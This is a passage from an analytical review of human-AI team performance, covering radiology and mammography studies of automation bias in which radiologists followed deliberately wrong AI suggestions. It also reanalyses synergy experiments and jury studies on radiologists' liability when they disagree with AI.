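The rows come from different studies with different scans, which weakens the apparent finding of uplift without synergy. For example, the AI's sensitivity was 94% on scans from the researchers' own institutions and 85% on scans from elsewhere, so the 89% depends on how many studies of each kind the review included. A one-point difference between the AI and three results for assisted readers means very little.

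Husarek and colleagues also identified 14 commercial products for finding fractures on CT. All are meant to support a reader or sort scans by urgency, not to work alone, yet researchers have mostly tested these systems alone. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, blame academic incentives for this kind of mismatch, because studies in which AI outperforms physicians attract more attention than studies of how the two work together.

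### What happened on the 23 questions the AI got wrong

Even an experiment with all three arms may not show how people respond to the AI's mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) reported synergy on three tasks. Participants judged whether book reviews were positive or negative, did the same for beer reviews, or answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers randomly assigned 283 people to work alone and 1,338 to work with an AI that displayed its answer, confidence and usually an explanation.

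Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the data and separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong.

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| AI errors | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| People with AI | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Perfect selection | 96.9% | 97.8% | 85.5% |
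| Effect of the AI on people when it was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Effect of the AI on people when it was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

People with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone on every task, but all the gains came from questions the AI got right. On each of the 23 questions it got wrong, people with AI did worse than people who had never seen its answer. Some loss is expected, but drops of 11 to 14 points are large.

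On the book reviews, people alone did better than the AI alone. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the AI or an unaided person had it would have beaten people alone by 9.2 points. The actual team beat them by 3.5 points, which is 38% of the possible gain. Teams achieved 36% of the possible gain on beer reviews and 21% on the LSAT.

The overall result depends on how often the AI is right. For the book reviews, the effect on people was:

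0.84 × 6.3 − 0.16 × 10.9 = +3.5 points

If the AI had been wrong on half the questions and people had reacted to it in the same way, the effect would have been:

0.5 × 6.3 − 0.5 × 10.9 = −2.3 points

The AI would then seem to harm the same people, even though their habits hadn't changed. In practice they might notice the mistakes and become more careful. Still, the calculation shows why a test set enriched with AI errors can give a very different answer from an ordinary one.

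This also makes it harder to identify the people who work best with AI. Participants differed widely in how readily they followed the AI, and on the beer reviews and the LSAT they differed in this almost as much as in the quality of their judgement. Someone who follows the AI readily will score well with an accurate system and badly with a poor one, even though their own skill hasn't changed.

Riedl and Weidmann then asked whether the synergy would hold for other questions of the same kind. Bansal's team had accounted for chance in who took part but not in which questions they chose. When both were included, the human-AI team's lead over its better member was 3.6 points on book reviews (interval 1.0 to 6.6), 4.8 on beer reviews (1.0 to 7.2) and 4.2 on the LSAT (−2.1 to 9.9). The estimated LSAT gain is about as large as the others, but it comes from only twenty questions, too few for us to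 be confident that it would hold for new ones.

### Gains in conversation with a chatbot

Bansal's participants could only accept or reject what the AI showed them. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed ChatBench, a dataset by Chang and colleagues in which people could talk to an AI. It contains 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine others with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model.

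Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and participants' ability, the researchers estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. People using either model did better than people alone and better than that model alone. The 32-point gap between the two models shrank to about six points when people used them.

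Working with an AI improved people's accuracy even on questions that the AI, tested alone, got right no more than half the time. Someone with a 50% chance of answering such a question unaided would have an estimated 69% chance with the AI. On questions the AI usually got right, the same person's chance would rise from 50% to an estimated 80%. In Bansal's data, by contrast, people lost accuracy on every question the AI got wrong.

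The two findings are not quite comparable, however. Bansal's AI gave everyone the same wrong answer, but a chatbot that fails a question 60% of the time still gets it right 40% of the time. A user's wording or follow-up questions may also draw out a better answer than the standard test did. Some of the gain on these hard questions may therefore come from people accepting the AI's correct answers.

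A stricter test covered questions that both the person and the AI were more likely to get wrong than right. Teams did 4.6 points better on these (interval 0.9 to 8.1) than they would have by always following whichever member was more accurate on each question. This suggests that some teams worked out answers that neither member would usually have reached alone, which people cannot do if they only accept or reject the AI's advice.

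People in this dataset were also fairly good at choosing whom to believe. Some gave a provisional answer before the chat, so we can calculate how often they adopted the AI's correct answer when their own was wrong (relative AI reliance) and how often they kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance). The two rates add up to 100% for a person who switches at random, since someone who switches in 30% of disagreements adopts 30% of the good advice and keeps 70% of their own correct answers. The sum was 147% in the chatbot data, about 115% for Chen's radiologists, and 102% for the people who sorted hotel reviews in Schemmer's experiment. The comparison is rough, because Riedl and Weidmann counted the AI as right or wrong according to its usual performance on a question, not what it told the participant.

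Skill at working with the AI correlated only moderately (0.34) with skill at working alone. People whose messages took account of what the AI knew or was likely to know did better with it, but not alone. Other LLMs rated the messages for this quality, and nobody was assigned to write a certain way, so good messages may be a sign of some other skill.

Nobody randomly assigned people to a conversation or to fixed advice either, so the contrast with Bansal's data may come from differences in questions, participants and AI systems. Conversation is clearly not enough for synergy, because the physicians in the GPT-4 trial could also chat freely and still scored far below what the model scored with the researchers' prompt.

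### Whether to compare teams with people or with AI

Hekler and Buettner argue that medical studies should compare physicians with AI to physicians without it. Regulators require human oversight and hospitals use AI to support decisions, so AI alone is not an option. They would prefer studies that measure the team's accuracy, the time it takes, the physician's confidence and how well the tool fits into the working day. In their view, contests between AI and physicians show little about practical value and encourage the misleading idea that AI should replace clinicians.

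Vaccaro and colleagues accept part of this. They consider uplift an appropriate measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They also note that a person may be worth including to prevent rare but very serious mistakes, even when the AI is more accurate on average. But they think most people who discuss the potential of human-AI teams assume the team will beat both members, since otherwise one would simply use the better member alone.

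An AI-only baseline is useful even where a physician must decide. Suppose two tools each raise physicians' accuracy from 75% to 80%. A study that measured only this uplift would rate them as equal, but alone, one tool scores 78% and the other 95%. Physicians add something to the weaker tool, so the best way to improve results further may be to build a better AI. With the stronger tool, physicians gain only 5 of the 20 percentage points they could have gained by following it, so the hospital should look at how it presents the advice and why physicians reject it.

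The comparison needed depends on who is deciding what. A hospital that may not remove the physician has to choose between a physician with the tool and one without it, and uplift measures that difference. A regulator considering whether a physician must read every scan needs to know whether the physician makes the result better or worse than the AI's alone, which uplift can't show. The requirement for a human decision is itself a policy that somebody has to justify. For AI that reads images, scoring the AI alone takes little extra work because the researchers already have the cases and the AI's output. Hekler and Buettner's concern is still a good reason to interpret that score cautiously, since a high score on selected cases does not show that the AI would be safe by itself.

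Ferrario and colleagues object to synergy as a standard for a different reason. They formally define it as a yes-or-no property, scored 1 for a team that achieves it and 0 for any other. The law students who narrowly beat the AI at checking court filings would get a 1, although the difference may have been luck. A team one point behind the AI and a team 20 points behind would both get a 0.

That objection is easy to answer. Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could use a continuous measure, and Hedges' g is one. Vaccaro and colleagues had already called for measures that include time, money and how serious different errors are.

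It is harder to answer their point that synergy can only be measured afterwards, on cases whose right answers are known. A doctor with a new patient can't tell from a past result whether to believe the AI this time. Every accuracy figure has this limitation, including uplift, but a team's result is especially likely to go out of date because both the person's habits and the AI can change. Ferrario and colleagues therefore propose treating past synergy as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, along with how its users are trained and whether its results hold up after software updates. An update that makes the AI more accurate overall could still introduce mistakes that its users haven't learned to expect.

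## Two radiology experiments with invented AI results

Two groups published experiments in 2023 on how radiologists respond when a simulated AI makes mistakes, one using mammograms and the other chest X-rays. In both, radiologists made many more errors when the simulated AI was wrong. Only the chest X-ray experiment recorded how the same radiologists judged the same images without AI, so it shows much more clearly how many of those errors the AI caused.

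### Ten correct suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which records how suspicious it looks:

- Category 1 means there is nothing to report, and category 2 means a finding is clearly benign.
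- Category 3 means probably benign and usually leads to an early repeat scan.
- Categories 4 and 5 mean suspicious and highly suspicious, and both normally lead to a biopsy.

Two further categories are for incomplete examinations (0) and cancers that a biopsy has already confirmed (6). A category helps doctors decide what to do next but is not a diagnosis, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, which published the study.

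In Dratsch's experiment, a rating counted as correct only if it matched the right category, so some of the errors would matter little to a patient. Rating a 2 as a 1 changes nothing, and a 5 rated as a 4 still leads to a biopsy. The error rates are therefore not rates of missed cancers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a later study of breast imaging, does not count such errors, because it scores only whether readers chose the right group out of 1–2, 3 and 4–5.

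The mock software appeared to load and analyse each mammogram, then displayed a heat map that the radiologist could turn off. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of its suggestions on the next 40 mammograms were wrong. The table combines the results with details of the three groups from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Number | Average mammography experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
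|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The difference between right and wrong suggestions was statistically significant in every group. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives an average of 2.8 years of experience for the inexperienced group and 15.2 for the very experienced group, so these labels seem to describe experience with mammograms rather than with radiology as a whole.

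Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. The inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2. Lead author Thomas Dratsch told RSNA that the researchers had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced radiologists but were surprised that the suggestions also affected experts.

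The ten correct suggestions at the start were there to make the AI credible, as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, and they gave the radiologists good reason to trust it. Suppose someone begins with no idea how accurate a system is, treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If they see *n* suggestions and can tell that all are right, the probability that the next one is also right is:

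(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten correct suggestions, this is 11/12, or about 92%. The AI's accuracy on the remaining mammograms was 70%, and a real system with that accuracy would get its first ten right only about 3% of the time. The experiment therefore tests how radiologists respond when a system that seemed reliable gets worse, rather than when it has been wrong 30% of the time from the start. A system could get worse in a hospital after a software update or a change of scanner. Dratsch and colleagues had no comparison group that skipped the first ten suggestions, so their results don't show how much difference those suggestions made.

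### How much of the difference the AI caused

Accuracy was 37 to 60 percentage points lower when the suggestion was wrong, but this difference does not measure the harm done by wrong suggestions. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026), a review for ultrasound staff, implies that it does by stating that accuracy collapsed "despite the underlying images being identical." The original paper's abstract does not support this statement. It describes wrong suggestions on 12 of 40 mammograms and does not mention showing the same mammogram with a right suggestion to some radiologists and a wrong one to others.

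Elnaeem also writes that readers accepted wrong suggestions more readily when they made a lesion look benign. The abstract doesn't report this result, and the only direction of error it mentions is suggestions that rated a lesion too high.

Nor did the radiologists read any of the mammograms without AI, which Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The difference they measured combines three things:

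R − W = (R − U₁) + (U₁ − U₂) + (U₂ − W)

The experiment measured only *R*, the radiologists' accuracy on the mammograms with right suggestions, and *W*, their accuracy on those with wrong ones. *U*₁ and *U*₂ are what the same radiologists would have scored on those two sets without AI. The first term is the help from right suggestions, the second is the difference in difficulty between the two sets, and the third is the harm from wrong suggestions.

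For example, suppose the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60% on the first set and 45% on the second without AI. The 60-point difference would then be 20 points of help, 15 points of difficulty and 25 points of harm. If the images had been identical, the difficulty part would be zero, but the difference would still add the help from right suggestions to the harm from wrong ones.

The wrong suggestions probably still did considerable harm. Someone choosing at random among five categories would be right 20% of the time, so the inexperienced radiologists did no better than guessing on the 12 mammograms. Difficult images alone seem unlikely to explain such a low score.

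The pattern across the groups also suggests that less experienced radiologists relied more on the AI. Despite very different experience, the three groups scored within three points of each other when the AI's suggestions were right, but they were 26 points apart when the suggestions were wrong. However, the same pattern could arise if the cases with right suggestions were easy for everyone and the cases with wrong ones were hard enough to separate experts from beginners.

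Having readers also judge the same images without AI separates these explanations. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. They suspected something on the other 37%, but the unaided readings give no sign that the AI caused this.

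### A follow-up with explanations and warnings

Dratsch suggested to RSNA that software could reduce automation bias by displaying its confidence, and that hospitals could teach users how a system reasons. Dratsch and two co-authors from the mammography study also worked on a larger experiment that tested explanations. For *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) recruited 92 radiologists, two thirds of them from Iran and the rest from Europe. Each radiologist read 15 mammograms and rated each breast separately, giving 30 ratings. The researchers told them that the AI was real. The AI's suggestions were wrong for eight of the 30 breasts, six times by one category and twice by two.

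Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others could also open a heat map, or a heat map and a chart of the features that had supposedly influenced the AI, such as the shape and edges of a lump. A senior radiologist had made up all these explanations. In a second part of the study, everyone had access to the explanations, but some first watched a video about AI's strengths, its weaknesses or both.

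Neither the explanations nor the videos made a significant difference. Overall, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Their accuracy across all ratings was 64%, compared with 73% for the AI's suggestions. The result is weak evidence about the charts, because participants looked at them for more than two seconds in only 9% of the cases where they were available. They opened the heat maps in 83%.

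This experiment used a single series of 15 mammograms, without a separate opening set of correct suggestions. Radiologists still did about as badly when the suggestions were wrong as the two less experienced groups in Dratsch's study. An opening set is therefore probably not needed to produce such a low score, although it may increase trust.

The main weakness of both studies is that they had no arm in which radiologists worked without AI. In the second study, radiologists had to click a button to see each AI suggestion, and they skipped it for 16% of the mammograms. They were right 61% of the time without seeing the suggestion and 65% of the time after seeing it. But they chose when to skip, and the breasts they rated correctly without the suggestion were mostly clearly normal or clearly abnormal, so the 61% doesn't show how they would have done without AI on the breasts with wrong suggestions.

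The types of error radiologists made are better evidence that the AI influenced them. Based on the published percentages, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, radiologists chose the same wrong category about 65% of the time, the right category 28% of the time, and another wrong category only about 7% of the time. If these breasts had just been hard to rate, we would expect more errors in other categories. Radiologists' average errors were also largest on the two breasts where the AI was off by two categories. However, the researchers may have placed some wrong suggestions where radiologists would have made the same mistake anyway.

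### The same 90 chest X-rays, read four times

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) could measure the harm from wrong AI results directly because their radiologists first read every image without AI. Six radiologists at one US hospital judged the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, which were at least a month apart and on average almost four months apart. Half the X-rays came from patients with biopsy-confirmed lung cancer, and half from patients with no lump on a CT scan. For each X-ray, the radiologist decided whether to recommend a follow-up CT.

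The researchers told the radiologists they were evaluating several AI programs, a different one in each session after the first, but there was no AI. Michael Atalay, a chest radiologist and co-author, had chosen every result, and the results were the same each time. The word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image, and the experimenter read it aloud.

The supposed AI called 4 of the 45 cancers normal and 8 of the 45 healthy images abnormal, giving it a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 82%. For a yes-or-no result, the AUC is the average of the two, here 0.87. The researchers had told the radiologists that every program's AUC was above 0.85, so they misled the radiologists about the source of the results but not about their accuracy.

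After the unaided session, there were three sessions with AI:

- **Kept, no box.** The researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file.
- **Deleted, no box.** They told them that the result would not be saved.
- **Kept, with box.** The result would stay on file, and a box marked the suspicious area whenever it was abnormal.

The order of the first two sessions varied between radiologists, and the session with the box was always last. The table shows errors on the 12 images with wrong AI results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The first row gives the radiologists' errors on the same images before they saw any AI result.

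| Condition | Missed cancers when the AI result was "Normal" (4 images) | False alarms when the AI result was "Abnormal" (8 images) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) | 51.4% (19.4–82.3) |
| Kept, no box | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) | 86.0% (67.5–94.8) |
| Deleted, no box | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) | 80.5% (59.0–92.2) |
| Kept, with box | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) | 80.5% (52.7–93.8) |

When the AI was wrong, radiologists missed significantly more cancers in all three AI conditions than without AI. False alarms also rose in all three, but the increase with the box was not quite significant (p = 0.052). The paper's abstract describes all these increases as significant. On the other 78 images, where the AI was right, the radiologists did better with it than without it.

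### What the unaided session adds

Radiologists judged the eight healthy images correctly 49% of the time without AI and only 14% of the time in the first AI condition. The wrong AI results therefore lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points, and the difficulty of the images accounts for most of the remaining errors. Without the unaided session, the AI's effect would look as large as it did in Dratsch's study.

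The four cancers were much easier. Radiologists caught 97% of them without AI and 67% when the AI wrongly called them normal and the radiologists expected its result to be kept on file, so almost all the misses were due to the AI. In *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2023), Michael Bernstein said the researchers had not expected wrong results to also mislead radiologists on less ambiguous cases.

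Bernstein and colleagues argue that wrong AI results would do even more harm in practice, because they had to plant the errors on images that radiologists were likely to judge correctly, where a wrong result should have less influence. That was true of the images with cancer but not of the healthy ones, about half of which the radiologists got wrong without AI.

### Repeated readings and a fixed order

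The radiologists read the same images four times, so they may have remembered an image or how they judged it. Dratsch's study avoided this problem. The unaided session also always came first, so any change over time could look like an effect of the AI. For instance, the radiologists might have become more cautious over the 16 months of the study.

Greater caution can't explain the main result, because a more cautious radiologist raises more false alarms but misses fewer cancers, and here both kinds of error increased. The radiologists probably didn't just become worse either, because in the same sessions they improved on the images where the AI was right. The AI's results are the obvious explanation for these opposite changes. If the radiologists remembered any of their first answers, that should have made them more consistent and so reduced the AI's influence.

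The fixed order makes it even harder to judge the effect of the box. When the AI's result stayed on file, radiologists missed 20.7% of the four cancers with the box and 33.0% without it, a significant difference. But the box can't have pointed them to these cancers, because it appeared only when the AI's result was abnormal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images, leaving radiologists more attention for those marked normal. The radiologists may also have done better because this was their fourth look at the same X-rays. Varying the order of all the AI conditions would have helped distinguish these explanations.

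### What six radiologists can support

The published results come from only five of the six radiologists. The researchers sensibly excluded the sixth, who had suspected that the study was about the readers' behaviour and had not noticed whether the researchers would keep or delete the AI's results. The paper lists all six radiologists as authors, although the researchers explained the deception to them only after the last session.

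In each condition, five radiologists read four cases in which the AI missed a cancer. That gives 20 readings, so one changed decision moves the raw percentage by five points. The eight false alarms give 40 readings per condition. By comparison, Dratsch's 27 radiologists provided 324 readings with wrong suggestions.

The experiment is still good evidence that wrong results misled these radiologists on these images, because the changes were large and each radiologist served as their own comparison. We can't reliably estimate from it how much a wrong result would affect radiologists in general, because others might be more sceptical and four cancers can't represent all the ways an AI might miss one. Dratsch's study had more radiologists but no unaided reading, which an even larger sample could not have replaced.

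### Keeping or deleting the AI's result

Bernstein and colleagues expected radiologists to be less willing to contradict an AI if the disagreement would stay on file. Co-author Grayson Baird told The Brown Daily Herald that a radiologist could be right in 100 disagreements with an AI and still have the one mistake in a patient's file used against them.

The experiment only weakly supports this idea. Radiologists raised false alarms on 86.0% of the healthy images when they expected the AI's result to stay on file and 80.5% when they did not. The researchers report this difference as significant (p = 0.03), but it amounts to about two of 40 readings. If the raw counts differed by only two, a simple paired test could not have found a significant difference, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model. The rates of missed cancers were 33.0% and 26.7%, a difference of about one of 20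 readings, which was not significant.

The effect could be larger in practice, because the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient could sue them. The researchers consider this the most important limitation. It is a reason to run another test, but it doesn't show that deleting the results would help.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

The group later tested whether radiologists have reason to fear such lawsuits. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical cases. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, the jurors were in two groups, of 652 and 682 people. One group considered a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain, and the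 other considered a radiologist who had missed a cancer.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the case. In the brain case, 56% sided with the patient when there was no mention of AI, and nearly 75% did so when an AI had found the bleeding. When the AI had missed it too, 50% sided with the patient. If the researchers divided the participants evenly, each version had about 130 people. With groups of that size, chance is unlikely to explain the increase to 75% but could easily explain the decrease to 50%. The results therefore show that contradicting a correct AI hurts a radiologist's defence, but it is unclear whether agreeing with a wrong AI helps.

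Jurors were more lenient toward radiologists when told how often the AI made mistakes. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, telling jurors how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. AuntMinnie reports that jurors told the AI's error rates also judged radiologists who had disagreed with the AI less harshly.

In March 2026, the researchers published a second experiment based on the brain case (described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). This time, the AI always found the bleeding and the radiologist always missed it. Some of the 282 participants learned that the radiologist had examined the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, and others that the radiologist had examined it both before and after. Nearly 75% of the first group thought the radiologist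 had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% of the second.

Hospitals that adopt the second procedure would also get a record of the radiologist's answer before the AI could influence it, which researchers need to calculate the two rates of reliance. But reading every scan twice takes time. AJMC (2026), a health care news outlet, points out that the study also left open whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI misses something.

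Because these experiments tested jurors rather than radiologists, they show that the fear of contradicting an AI is reasonable, but not how much it changes the way radiologists read scans. Baird told Penn State that this fear gives radiologists an incentive to agree with the AI, and that patients undergo unnecessary follow-up tests as a result. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has already received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

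Deleting the AI's results would make it harder to investigate such cases. Elnaeem recommends that staff instead document the AI's role and their reasons for overriding it, so that hospitals can learn from disagreements and monitor the software. A difference of about two readings in 40 is too small to justify losing that record.

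## Mammography with a real AI's output: altered advice and the system's own mistakes

The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues used suggestions that the researchers had made up. Two studies published in 2026 used the output of real AI systems. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, changed some of a system's recommendations to make them wrong. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, chose mammograms on which a commercial system had already made mistakes and left its output unchanged. In both studies the radiologists also read the same mammograms without AI.

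### Recommendations moved by one category

In Pesapane's study, six breast radiologists each read the same 200 mammograms three times between March and June 2024, with at least a month between sessions. They read them first without AI, then with a category recommended by the AI, and finally with the category and a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. Half of the mammograms showed cancer.

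The AI's categories resembled those of BI-RADS. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved the recommendation up or down by one category on 30% of the mammograms, a mistake small enough to be believable. The radiologists sometimes saw the recommendation before answering and sometimes only after giving a first answer. The table shows the results for the altered recommendations, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports them.

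| | AI first: radiologist followed the wrong recommendation | Radiologist first: radiologist gave up a correct answer for the wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Category only | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
| Category and heatmap | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

When the AI's output came first without a heatmap, the two least experienced radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 25 of 60 readings (41.7%), compared with 18 of 60 (30.0%) for the two most experienced. With only two people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

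As in Dratsch's study, a one-category error would not always matter to a patient. If the AI was already wrong, changing its recommendation could have corrected it, so the method reliably creates errors only in cases that the AI got right.

### Errors the radiologists would have made without AI

The count of 61 includes only readings in which the radiologist's first answer was correct, so it leaves out mistakes that had nothing to do with the AI. Dividing it by all 180 readings understates how often radiologists gave way, because some first answers must have been wrong and could not count. Without AI, the radiologists were right on 86.2% of the unaltered mammograms. If they did equally well on the altered ones, about 155 of the 180 first answers were correct, and they gave up 39% of those. Their relative self-reliance would then be 61%, against 89% for Chen's radiologists reading prostate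 scans, though moving one category is a smaller concession than reversing a diagnosis of cancer.

The count of 65 is harder to interpret because it may include errors the radiologists would have made anyway. AuntMinnieEurope's account does not mention subtracting such errors, and a radiologist can choose the neighbouring category without an AI's advice. At the same 86.2% accuracy, the radiologists would have been wrong in about 25 of the 180 readings. Even if all 25 errors had matched the altered recommendation, the AI would still account for about 40 of the 65.

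The same subtraction would leave only 7 of the 32 errors in the session with heatmaps. Failing to subtract exaggerates the harm from wrong advice and may hide how much of that harm disappeared in the last session. This estimate assumes that the altered mammograms were about as difficult as the others and that the researchers scored both the same way. The unaided session covered all 200 mammograms, so the researchers could replace the estimate with an actual count.

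In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Aubreville (2026) counted only cases where wrong advice overturned a correct independent judgement. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI. The rate of these reversals was 7%. Time pressure did not make them more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

The 7% rate is much lower than Pesapane's 34%, but such rates depend heavily on the denominator. If the radiologist answered first in half of the 1,200 readings in Pesapane's second session, the 61 reversals would be 34% of the readings with an altered recommendation but only 10% of all 600 readings in which the radiologist answered first.

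### Advice before or after the reader's own judgement

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, an article for radiology teachers, Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's output. He says that, of the available protections against anchoring (staying too close to an answer one has already seen), this one takes the least effort.

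His own experiment gives this advice little support. The radiologists accepted the AI's wrong answer in 61 readings when they had answered first and in 65 when they had not, and they would probably have made some of those 65 errors without the AI. Recording a first answer helps researchers measure reliance, but it does not stop the radiologist from giving up a correct answer.

Better evidence for having people answer before they see the software's output comes from computer-aided detection, an older kind of software. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants searched mammograms in which cancer was rare. Some saw the software's marks from the start, while others searched first, then saw the marks and could change their answer. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and did not raise noticeably more false alarms. The results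 did not support other researchers' fear that people would search less carefully if they knew the software would check their work.

Searching first had a small drawback, however. When the software had correctly marked the cancer, participants who searched first missed it 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who saw the mark from the start. They were probably less willing to accept a correct mark after deciding there was nothing to find. Answering first may therefore protect against the software's mistakes but lead people to reject some of its correct findings, which makes it less worthwhile with a more accurate system.

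A colleague's wrong opinion can also mislead. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who read after a human with second readers who read after an AI. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms. Neither Pesapane nor Taib included wrong advice from a person, so their results don't show that radiologists defer to an AI more than they would to a colleague.

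### Sixty cases chosen for the AI's own mistakes

Taib's ten readers worked for the National Health Service (NHS) Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They first judged 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they judged the same 60 with Lunit's commercial AI system, which marked every region it scored at 10 or more on a scale from 0 to 100. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes in both rounds. The correct answers came from pathology or three years of follow-up.

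| | AI marked a suspicious region | AI did not flag the case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| No cancer | 14 | 6 | 20 |

On this set, the AI's sensitivity was 65% (26/40) and its specificity was 30% (6/20). It flagged 40 of the 60 cases. Flagging 40 cases at random would, on average, have given slightly higher sensitivity (67%) and specificity (33%).

These figures don't measure how good the system is, because the researchers determined them by choosing the cases. If they had added 100 more cancers that the AI had found, its sensitivity would have risen to 126/140, or 90%, with no change to the software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a different system, Google's, on 115,973 NHS mammograms and found a specificity of 94.3%. At that specificity, researchers would need mammograms from about 250 healthy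 women to collect 14 false alarms. Taib's set can therefore show how readers respond to mistakes, but it can't provide a meaningful AI-only baseline for judging synergy.

Readers' median sensitivity on the 14 cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found ten, most of the 14, alone but only five or six with the AI. Alberdi's reanalysis of CAD found a similar drop, but it compared different groups of readers. In this study the same people read the same cases both times, so differences between readers or cases can't explain the drop.

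### Why false alarms also fell

On the 14 healthy cases where the AI marked a harmless region, median specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI, although false marks might be expected to cause more false alarms. A typical reader cleared three of these women without AI and five or six with it.

The radiologists' specificity with the false marks was 39%, so a typical reader still wanted to recall eight or nine of the 14 healthy women. That is not good, although Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that the radiologists handled the false marks well, "maintaining good specificity". They did do better than they had alone, on cases that had looked suspicious to them from the start.

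The change looks less puzzling when both results are expressed as recall rates. With AI, readers recalled fewer women in both groups: 39% of the missed cancers, down from 71%, and 61% of the healthy women, down from 79%. They may simply have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, perhaps because they had got used to a set with unusually many suspicious cases.

Every reader worked without AI first, so this explanation is hard to rule out. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used the same order and the same six-week gap. Greater reluctance could not explain the results of Bernstein and colleagues, whose radiologists made more errors of both kinds. In Taib's study, however, it would produce the observed pattern of more missed cancers and fewer false alarms.

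Recalls for the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would help test this. They should have fallen if readers had become generally reluctant to recall women, and stayed level or risen if readers were responding to the AI. But the abstract gives accuracy only for the two groups of AI errors. Recalls fell by 32 points for the missed cancers and by 18 for the healthy women, which suggests that the missing marks had an effect of their own. With 14 cases in each group, though, that difference is weak evidence.

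The AI's scores suggest another explanation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case with three AI marks, two scored 35 out of 100 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on this case without AI, but only two did with AI. The study counts the case as an AI false alarm because the marks were visible, but a reader already worried about the region might take a score of 10 as reassurance.

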